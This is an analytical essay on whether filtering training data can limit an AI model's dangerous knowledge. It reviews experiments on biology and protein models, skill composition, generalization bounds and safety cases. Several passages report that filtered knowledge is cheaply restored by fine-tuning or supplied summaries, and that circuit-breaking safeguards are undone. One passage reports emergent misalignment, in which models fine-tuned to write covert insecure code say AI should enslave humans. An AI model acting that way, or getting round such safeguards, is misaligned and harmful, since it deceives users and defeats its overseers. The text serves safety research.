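O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance*, using models of 6.9 billion parameters. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more specialized text. The models differed only in which documents the team had removed from the training data.

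The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for about 6,000 terms typical of papers on dangerous biology. Roughly nine documents in ten contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The second stage scored the rest with a *classifier*, a small program trained to sort documents, and the team dropped those that scored above a threshold. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation for training.

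The "strong" filter skipped the second stage and rejected every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4 per cent in the final part. The "weak" filter used the classifier in the final part and removed 5.0 per cent of the documents there.

The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A model that always chooses the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others.

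| Model | Biology test, all answers shown | Biology test, answers rated separately | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

When the models rated answers separately, filtering brought the score down to about the level of guessing. When they saw all four answers together, the weakly filtered model scored 9 points above guessing, half the unfiltered model's lead of 18. Some of those 9 points may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology, but an analyst estimating the worst case can't assume so. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original questions, so it is unclear how well the same filter would work on a model that would otherwise master the subject.

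### Restoring the knowledge

Anyone with a copy of a model can *fine-tune* it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 24,453 papers about biological threats, the same kind of papers that the test's questions came from. Training covered the collection twice, for a total of 305 million tokens.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the project, reports that every model's score rose but the filtered models stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. Models with *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's processing of a chosen topic, returned to the unfiltered model's score after a little fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

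This is a large improvement over earlier safeguards, but 305 million tokens is less than 0.06 per cent of the original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost about $50 in computing time. They also describe it as restoring the lost performance, which goes further than EleutherAI's account. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can fine-tune a model for a hundred steps can easily continue for thousands. They expect the documents to be harder to get, because creating the WMDP tests and their collections of papers cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous papers should be harder to assemble than harmless substitutes.

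An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help write 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. A search tool could therefore supply much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the summaries, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and summaries together.

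O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the papers directly, so the model might add little. This is a fair point about experts, but it is weaker for beginners, who may find the right paper and still need the model to explain it.

### Recognizing what to remove

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a "medium"-sized model on the rest. Its accuracy on harmful questions was 30.8 per cent, compared with 33.7 per cent without the filter and 25 per cent for guessing. Anthropic describes this as a 33 per cent reduction because it counts only accuracy above guessing. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not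 fall significantly. Chen and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, but recommended it for future study.

Chen and colleagues also compared six ways of recognizing a harmful document. The most accurate method, when tested on documents that language models had written for the purpose, was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a description of what to flag. Running it on all the training data would have been too expensive, so they added it as a second step after a cheaper classifier. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly *better* on harmful questions than one trained without any filter. They suggest that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

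A classifier's accuracy on sample documents was a poor guide to how much harmful knowledge the finished model would have. This is a serious problem for using training data as a bounding quantity, because the measurement should be as reliable in use as in testing, just as a pressure gauge that was accurate in the workshop should also be accurate on the tank.

### Tests across model sizes

In 2026, Rathi and Radford examined how the effect of filtering training data changes as models grow. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens within them.

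The study measured the damage as lost training compute. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both gaps grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss outside biology and medicine.

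Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They mainly studied a cheaper alternative to filtering, in which a model stores each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, in a separate small block of parameters. Deleting a block removed the subject about as well as filtering did. One training run with four blocks gives 16 versions of the model, so a developer could give the full version to vetted researchers and a reduced one to everyone else.

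Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that nobody has tried the method on a model as large as the leading ones. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

A gap that widens with size is encouraging, but it is only the difference between each filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size. A worst-case bound has to cover the filtered model's own abilities, which may improve even as the gap widens. Maiwald and colleagues observed this in *protein language models*, which learn from the chains of amino acids that make up proteins. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

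Researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and compared the models' predictions about mutations in viral proteins with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore gained about 36 per cent as much from the increase in size (margin of error 13 to 60 per cent). A developer who kept the same filter and built a larger model would get more of the unwanted ability from the same permitted data, so the amount of ability a given dataset produces is not fixed.

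### The price of recovery

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered protein models on the missing viruses, which restored them to the level of the unfiltered models. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. Anyone can download most of the necessary protein sequences, so a shortage of data would do little to slow an attacker, though it might in other fields. At 650 million parameters, restoring performance on the group of viruses that includes the most dangerous pathogens took roughly a third as much computation as on the group that needed the most.

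In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of a language model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel, the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

They then tried to make recovery harder. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. With this change, recovery took about 2.1 million tokens, roughly twenty times as many as without it, and the model's general performance barely declined.

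| Experiment | Removed material | Parameters | Fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Papers on biological threats | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | Test score still below the unfiltered model's |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | Predictions as good as the unfiltered model's |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | Medical documents | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens | Predictions as good as the unfiltered model's |
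| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | Medical documents | 1 billion | 2.1 million tokens | Predictions as good as the unfiltered model's |

These figures measure different things. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, and so predict their text well, long before it can answer an exam question about them. Findings on the effect of model size also conflict. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more.

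The figures also come only from the attacks that researchers tried. A successful attack shows the most effort that recovery could require, but a worst-case bound would need proof of the minimum, which a list of failed attacks cannot provide. O'Brien and colleagues describe their own tests as giving only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour.

### Inference from what remains

A model may also work out a missing fact from documents that nobody had a reason to remove. Treutlein and colleagues tested this with five tasks in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one, they fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. A city 344 kilometres from London, 878 from Berlin and 1,106 from Rome must be Paris or somewhere very close to it. The model could name the city as Paris and answer further questions about it on that basis, although no fine-tuning document had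 identified the city.

Other models were trained only on the results of individual coin flips, and could identify whether the coin was biased. Others were trained only on pairs of numbers, *x* and *f*(*x*), and could write out the rule *f* and compute its inverse. None of the models had worked examples in the prompt or wrote out reasoning before answering.

The models had learned about Paris and its location in their original training, and the experiment hid only the fact that the unnamed city was Paris. Reconstructing a laboratory method from hints in scattered papers would be much harder. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated structures. Even so, the result disproves the simple version of the chlorine argument, that a model cannot provide information that is not stated in any of its training documents.

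Maiwald and colleagues later tested a real filter by fine-tuning their largest model trained without viral proteins or their close relatives. They used laboratory measurements of *non-viral* proteins, all of which the filter would have allowed. The correlation between the model's predictions and measurements of viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. Fine-tuning closed 63 per cent of the gap to the original unfiltered model on these measurements, but only 33 per cent on a separate set of viral tests.

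Filtering out viral proteins also had very uneven effects. It made predictions about mutations much worse for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. The influenza predictions may have had little room to get worse, because this type of model is rather poor at predicting viral mutations even without the filter. However, the models did depend on having seen the particular family of viruses when the task was to fill in missing parts of a protein. How much a model can infer evidently varies with the task, so a developer would have to test each dangerous use separately.

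O'Brien and colleagues trained some filtered models on deliberately false versions of the biology papers, hoping that misinformation would make the real knowledge harder to learn. Instead, the models' scores often went up. The team suspects that the false papers made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions, in which case the models had not learned much real biology. Even so, the result is another reason not to judge a document's effect by whether its contents are true.

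### Effects outside the topic

Filtering by topic rests on the assumption that a document about computer code mostly affects what a model does with code. Betley and colleagues (2025) found an exception, now known as *emergent misalignment*, when they fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans.

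Models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also did not change in this way when the user in the examples had requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The effect seems to depend on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, which a filter for dangerous topics would not detect.

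In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven, appearing much more on some questions than on others. They recorded each model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a question. Activations from before the fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations in similar directions for the training examples and the unrelated test questions. The team also varied the training schedule but found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved in general.

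A developer might use such predictions to find likely problems before fine-tuning a model. The predictions would cover only the questions the developer thought to ask, so they could make testing more efficient but could not set an upper limit on the harm.

Removing examples of bad behaviour does not reliably prevent it either. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments in which researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which don't depend on particular facts. This distinction fits the evidence so far, and would mean that filtering might limit what a model knows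 about a pathogen, but would not stop an agent with access to a company's database from deleting it.

### Models trained on old texts

Models trained only on texts from before a certain date offer an unusually clean test of how far a model can get beyond its training data, because the discoveries made after that date are known. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model of 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. If no later text slipped into the data, the model has never read about general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A model that derived the theory from the physics of its day would show that a model can make a discovery that is missing from its training data.

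Luo and colleagues describe more modest tests. These check whether TypewriterLM understands language reasonably well, and use 2,344 historical events to find out what it knows and whether its knowledge stops at its cutoff. The cutoff needs checking because old texts are easily contaminated. A scan of a book from 1890 may include an introduction from 1990, and a model trained on that introduction could appear to have predicted the future. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a similar model for classical Chinese, points out that fine-tuning a modern model on old texts gives it no true cutoff, because the modern knowledge remains.

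Tests on later texts support the idea that missing data limits a model. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on Polish writing from before 1918, cites earlier research in which language models became worse at predicting text from after their training period. Making the models larger did not fix this by itself. Researchers in finance use the same limit by training a separate model for each year, so that no model is trained on text about the events it has to forecast.

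Much of what newspapers reported after 1913, such as election results, could not have been deduced from earlier books. But the chemistry of a poison has not changed since 1913, and a capable reader might work some of it out from principles known then. A model's ignorance of later events is therefore weak evidence that it could not reconstruct a scientific technique.

These models are also small, so if they failed to rediscover relativity, a much larger model with the same cutoff might still succeed. TypewriterLM trained on about a tenth as much text as the Deep Ignorance models, which were themselves small. Ranke-4B, another family of historical models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, trained on 80 billion tokens.

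### Filtering in a safety case

A developer can use filtering to support the claim that a model does no better than guessing on a named test without documents to consult, or that a particular fine-tuning attack takes longer to restore the knowledge than it would without the filter. These claims are useful because many people who might misuse a model have neither the right documents nor the skill to train it. EleutherAI likewise describes its aim as resisting attackers who lack data, and does not expect a filter to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good material.

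Each claim needs an operating limit. The claim about recall no longer holds if someone puts the missing material in the prompt or connects a search tool, and neither claim holds if someone fine-tunes the model in a way the testers did not try. A company can enforce these limits if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it publishes the parameters. A company that runs the model itself could even keep the removed material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. However, filtering is most needed for published models, because users can easily remove the other safeguards.

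Outsiders would also need to check that the filter worked. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered the training data of an openly published model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of the Deep Ignorance researchers, told the magazine that AI companies reveal very little about this stage of training, partly to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims.

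A regulator could ask companies for the kind of evidence that O'Brien and colleagues published: the filtering method, the share of documents removed, and test scores for otherwise identical models trained with and without the filter. For a leading model, training a second version without the filter would roughly double the cost, so a company would probably test smaller pairs of models and extrapolate. It would also need to show that the extrapolation holds, because the filtered protein models kept gaining ability as they grew.

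## Why generalization breaks the link between inputs and abilities

The filtered protein models got better at predicting viral mutations as they grew, although models of every size trained on the same virus-free data. Stored energy never grows like this. Two of the workshop's air tanks hold twice 1.2 million joules, and no arrangement of them can release more, even if one burst sets off the other:

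$$E(A\ \text{and}\ B) = E(A) + E(B)$$

An analyst who adds up the parts therefore has an upper limit for the whole.

Some physical hazards come from combinations. Mixing household bleach with an acidic cleaner releases chlorine gas, which neither product gives off in any quantity by itself. But the mixture cannot release more chlorine than the two bottles contain, so adding up the chlorine in each bottle still gives an upper limit.

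Abilities don't add up in this way. Suppose a developer trains a model on business letters, organization charts and invoices, none of which mention fraud. A model that can imitate a manager's style, work out who approves payments and lay out an invoice can also write a fraudulent payment request. An analyst who rated each kind of document separately might give each a hazard of zero, but a total of zero would not limit what the model can do by combining what it learned from them.

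The analyst could try to rate the combinations instead. The number of ways to choose *k* skills from a list of *N* is

$$\binom{N}{k} = \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}$$

A list of 1,000 skills gives 499,500 pairs and about 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> sets of five. Checking every set of five at one per second would take about 260,000 years.

### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) built the *Skill-Mix* test on this count. They collected 101 language skills that Wikipedia covers, such as metaphor, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as gardening. For each question, they picked *k* skills and a topic at random, and a model had to write a short text that illustrated all of them.

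In one task, GPT-4 had to write three sentences about duelling that showed a metaphor, a self-serving bias, some everyday physics and a statistical syllogism (an inference from what is true of most members of a group). It wrote as a duellist who claims to be certain of victory, as an object is certain to fall to the ground, and to be nimble, like most duellists of the same reputation, and who says only uneven ground could cause a defeat. Its first answer had four sentences, and it corrected the length when asked to check its work. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to answer a four-skill question themselves.

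The table gives the share of combinations for which at least one of a model's three attempts earned full marks. The stricter version drops the 17 most common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the text mentions by name.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
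| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

The two LLaMA-2 models learned from the same data, so an inventory of that data would be the same for both. Yet the larger model succeeded with 28 per cent of the pairs and the smaller one with 5 per cent.

GPT-4 might have been repeating combinations from its training data. To test this, Yu and colleagues estimated how often a given combination would occur in RedPajama, a large open collection of text. They put the average frequency of a skill at no more than 0.0144, the average frequency of a topic at no more than 0.0022, and the number of sentences at no more than 5 × 10<sup>10</sup>. If skills occur independently of one another, a combination of five skills and a topic appears on average at most

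$$0.0144^5 \times 0.0022 \times 5 \times 10^{10} \approx 0.07\ \text{times}$$

The collection could therefore illustrate at most about 7 per cent of these combinations, while GPT-4 succeeded with 12 per cent in the stricter version, so at least a third of its successes must have involved new combinations. For six skills, the collection could cover about 0.1 per cent of combinations, while GPT-4 succeeded with 8 per cent.

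The six-skill result is more convincing than the five-skill one. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, and if it were ten times the size of RedPajama, the estimate for five skills would rise from 7 per cent to 70 and the argument would fail. The estimate for six skills would rise from 0.1 per cent to 1, still well below GPT-4's 8 per cent success rate. However, Yu and colleagues checked the independence assumption only for pairs of skills, and skills that tend to occur together would appear in the training data more often than the formula implies. The 8 per cent may also represent only two or three successes, because leaving out every combination with a common skill probably reduced the 100 six-skill combinations to about 30. GPT-4 graded its own texts, though the researchers checked some of the grades by hand.

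For a list of 1,000 skills, the argument hardly depends on these details. Even if every sentence in RedPajama illustrated a different set of five skills, the sentences would cover only about 0.6 per cent of the possible sets. A developer who inspected every sentence would still have seen almost none of the combinations that a model might produce.

### Learning to combine

In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested whether weaker models could acquire this ability. They fine-tuned two small models on 13,957 short texts written by GPT-4, each showing one, two or three skills. The texts combined only literary and rhetorical skills, while skills from other fields, such as logic and common sense, appeared only on their own.

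The models nevertheless became much better at combining those other skills. For sets of three, LLaMA-2-13B's success rate rose from 4 to 37 per cent and Mistral-7B's from 8 to 49 per cent. When LLaMA-2-13B trained only on the single-skill texts, its rate rose only from 4 to 5 per cent, so the improvement came from seeing skills combined. The improvement was smaller for larger sets, with LLaMA-2-13B reaching 9 per cent with four skills and 2 per cent with five.

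This is a problem for limiting a model by filtering its training data. Training on fewer than 14,000 harmless texts, many of them exercises in metaphor and rhetoric, made the models better at combining skills from other fields, and a filter for dangerous topics would not be designed to remove such texts.

Among more recent models, the strongest lose little accuracy when they have to switch between skills, while weaker ones can lose a third or more. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 558 skills in nine fields to create tasks of two to ten steps, in which each step depends on earlier answers. For example, a model might have to derive a formula and then use the result to plan a schedule. The table compares average accuracy in five of the fields when a skill is tested alone and when it comes up within a mixed task.

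| Model | Single skill | Mixed task | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.9% | 19.9% | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4% | 15.8% | 12.6 |

These scores measure accuracy on single steps. If a model's mistakes were independent, one that gets 70 per cent of steps right would complete only about 3 per cent of ten-step tasks without a mistake. So although the strongest models keep most of their skill in a mixed task, they are far from reliable over a long one.

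He and colleagues also trained a version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on such tasks, rewarding it both for correct answers and for naming the skill each step needed. Its overall score rose from 34.4 to 68.4 per cent, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 70.0. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the test's format. Even so, anyone who had judged the model by its size, or by its score before this training, would have badly underestimated it.

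### What statistical learning bounds limit

Statisticians can prove limits on how a trained model will perform on cases it has not seen. For an error rate between 0 and 1, one standard *generalization bound* holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *R*<sub>train</sub> is the average error on the training examples, *R*<sub>new</sub> is the average error on new examples from the same source, *n* is the number of independent training examples, and *C* is the length of the trained model in bits, in a code chosen before training. For a one-megabyte model trained on a billion examples, the square root is about 0.053, so the error on new examples is at most 5.3 percentage points above the training error. For a ten-gigabyte model trained on the same number of examples, the square root is about 5.3, which makes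 the bound useless because no error rate can exceed 1.

Language models are very large files, so for a long time such bounds gave no information about them. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first useful bounds in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* by applying extreme compression to models of nearly a billion parameters. But the compressed models wrote poor text, as Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) pointed out in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. They based their bounds on the number of tokens instead of the much smaller number of documents. This allowed much gentler compression, and they obtained bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a model that people use in practice.

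These are good evidence that language models learn regularities as well as memorizing text. But a ceiling on a model's error guarantees a minimum level of ability, and a safety engineer planning for the worst case needs a maximum. A two-sided version of the formula would also limit how much better the model does on new cases than in training, but only on average. An average known to within 5 points cannot rule out a dangerous answer to one request in a million.

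The guarantee also depends on the new cases coming from the same source as the training examples. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, give a version that allows the source to change:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

*B* is the largest possible error on a single case, and Δ measures how much the two sources differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Once Δ reaches 0.5, the middle term alone equals *B*, so the formula allows any result. (The last term is correct only for a model chosen before anyone collected the data. A trained model would need an allowance for its complexity, like *C* above.) A company cannot keep Δ small on its own, because its customers decide what to ask.

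### Information as a conserved quantity

Information theory offers the nearest thing to a conservation law for a trained model. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If *f* is a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, then

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

where *c* is a fixed constant. To apply this to a language model, let *x* be the training data together with any random numbers used in training, and let *f* be the training program. The finished parameters cannot contain more information than these inputs. This looks very much like the energy account, in which a system cannot release more than it holds or receives.

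The rule does exclude some things. Suppose a bank chooses a 128-bit key at random and nothing about the key appears in the training data. No amount of training will teach the model the key, and each guess has about a 1 in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> chance of being right.

Most dangerous knowledge is not random, however. A few lines of code can print the first trillion prime numbers, so by this measure the list contains hardly more information than the code. Similarly, a simple program that tries every possible proof in order of length will eventually find the shortest proof of any provable theorem, so that proof contains hardly more information than the theorem's statement. By the same measure, AI systems added almost no information when they solved Erdős problems in 2026, although mathematicians had been unable to find the proofs.

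In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difficulty with AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. It used no records of human games. It started from the rules of chess and a learning procedure, both short, and improved by playing against itself for thousands of hours of chip time. It ended up with megabytes of learned parameters and played at a superhuman level, though an inventory of its inputs would have listed only the rules of chess and some code.

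Chess does favour AlphaZero, because the rules determine the outcome of every game and the program could test each idea by playing it out. A model cannot discover how a real virus behaves by playing out a few rules, so missing data may limit a model much more in the experimental sciences than in chess. But the conservation rule cannot measure this difference, because it counts everything that follows from the data as already present, however much computation it takes to work out.

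Finzi and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption in the classical measures, that the learner has unlimited computation. Such a learner could derive perfect play from the rules of chess and would gain nothing from AlphaZero's parameters. They propose a measure for learners with a limited amount of computation, *T*. Among all programs *P* that can run within that limit, they choose the one that minimizes

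$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data *X* with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure that the learner can extract, and the second measures the part that still looks random.

They tested the idea on a row of 64 cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. Language models were given the starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict it perfectly. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving as training went on, and the epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and take the same computation to run,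 yet they produced very different amounts of learnable structure.

The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the moves listed before the final position, and on the same games with the final position listed first. Putting the final position first made the moves harder to predict but gave the models more structure to learn. The difference disappeared when they trained with little computation. Counting the games or their bytes would not have distinguished the two sets.

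Epiplexity explains why the conservation rule helps so little, but it cannot serve as an equivalent of stored energy either. A dataset has no fixed epiplexity, because the amount usually grows with the learner's computation. Researchers estimate it by training a model and recording how its error falls, so the estimate comes only after the training it was supposed to limit. Their quicker method typically gives values several times higher than their more rigorous one. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity does not show which tasks the extracted structure will be useful for. Two datasets could have the same epiplexity even if one taught a model to play chess and the other taught it to break into computers.

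### The case that models generalize poorly

Some researchers would object that this overestimates language models. If models mostly repeat patterns from their training data and fail on anything else, a developer could treat that data as a practical limit on what they can do, even without a law that guarantees it.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence for this view. They trained small models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves every letter one place to the left. The models had to write out the intermediate steps as well as the answer. They were right every time on the kinds of problem they had trained on, 0.01 per cent of the time on a new combination of familiar operations, and never on operations they had not seen. Fine-tuned models with 8 and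 14 billion parameters showed similar trends.

When models had trained on the two operations in one order and had to apply them in the other, they always gave the correct answer, since the order does not affect the result. But they scored zero because they wrote the steps in the wrong order. This scoring is a fair test of whether the written reasoning is sound, but someone worried about harm would care more about the answer.

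The limit was also easy to remove. The models quickly learned to handle the missing kind of example after fine-tuning on data in which only about 0.015 per cent of examples, or one in 6,700, were of that kind. If real text worked the same way, a filter that let through such a small share might not prevent a model from learning the ability. Zhao, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial strings lack much of the richness of language.

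Experiments with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, have produced conflicting results. *OMEGA* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on separate mathematical skills. The model often scored above 69 per cent on those skills but improved much less on problems that needed two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where a problem required a new strategy.

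*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a much better result for programs that simulate bouncing objects. The model's success rate on combinations it had not practised, such as a box that both rotates and moves, rose from almost zero to between 60 and 70 per cent. The paper suggests that this is because parts of a program fit together like modules, while a mathematical combination may require a new step of reasoning. But this model, too, stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly repeating paths.

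Other studies help explain the disagreement. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), reinforcement learning could not teach models to combine operations if they had seen only single ones, but it could if they had also seen a few combined examples. *Select and Improve* (2026) found the same with chains of calculations. Models that had seen two-part chains learned to solve chains of three to five parts, while models without such examples did not improve. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) places more emphasis on how well a model has learned the separate skills beforehand.

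Even when models generalize, the results can be patchy. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training and built expressions with shapes they had not practised, but they remained weak at expressions that nest to the right, such as 50 − (3 × (4 + 7)).

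Most of these experiments used small models and deliberately left out examples that combined skills. The leading models learn from huge collections of text in which people constantly combine skills, so the failures probably apply to them only in part. GPT-6 Astra also scored 62.7 per cent on games without instructions, using the standard harness. That score is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that models merely repeat their training, even if some of its practice material was similar.

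The objection is still right about typical performance. If a model nearly always fails at unfamiliar combinations, most people who try to misuse it for one will not succeed. But a success rate of 0.01 per cent offers little protection against an attacker who can make thousands of attempts and check every result automatically, and even a score of zero does not prove that success is impossible.

Poor generalization also affects safeguards. Models learn from examples to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may fail to refuse an unusually worded request that it still understands. A developer who relies on models failing in unfamiliar situations has to consider that the refusals might fail before the model's abilities do.

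The limit can still be useful as an estimate of risk. Suppose an insurer runs a fixed model that nobody else can fine-tune, and the model has failed at some harmful task in all of 10,000 realistic trials. With 95 per cent confidence, its success rate is at most 3 in 10,000. If employees attempt the task ten times a year in similar ways, the chance of a success is then at most about 0.3 per cent a year. A developer who publishes the same model cannot offer that figure, because anyone who downloads it can train it on the missing examples and try a million times.

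## How to state a worst case for an AI system without a conserved quantity

The insurer can put a figure on its risk because it has fixed the model, the people who use it and the number of attempts. The author of a safety case can work in the same way. No single quantity limits an AI system's harm as joules limit the burst of an air tank, so the author has to combine several smaller claims and state how well the evidence supports each one. The work has five steps:

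1. Name the loss.
2. Set operating limits and enforce them outside the model.
3. Measure what the model can do when testers try hard, and add a margin.
4. Prove what can be proved.
5. State what would end the claim's validity.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) ties a safety case to "a given operational context", so the operating limits are part of the claim. Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's safety mathematically, and suggests that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe. This is weaker than a bound on harm, because limiting the chance of a disaster to 1 per cent does not limit how bad the disaster could be. A safety case should state which kind of bound applies to each loss.

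### Name the loss

Nobody can test the claim that a system "will not cause harm" until people agree on what counts as harm. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Two doctors who agree on every medical fact may still disagree about which choice does less harm.

The example supports the argument behind Young's proposal for robots, that no specification can cover every harm. The proof is only a sketch, and it assumes much of what it is meant to show, that anything external must contain information the specification lacks. A rule such as "more than 15,000 euros left the shop's account this month" refers to something outside the software, yet it gives a definite answer in every case. Young's argument is persuasive for "harm" but fails for a bank balance. A worst case should therefore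 name losses that two people with the same records would count the same way.

A worst-case statement also needs a threshold, so that readers can tell whether the bound is low enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would tolerate some interference with outsiders from OpenAI's training runs if the damage were well within the company's ability to pay and the company did pay. He regards unbounded damage as very different.

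### Set limits outside the model

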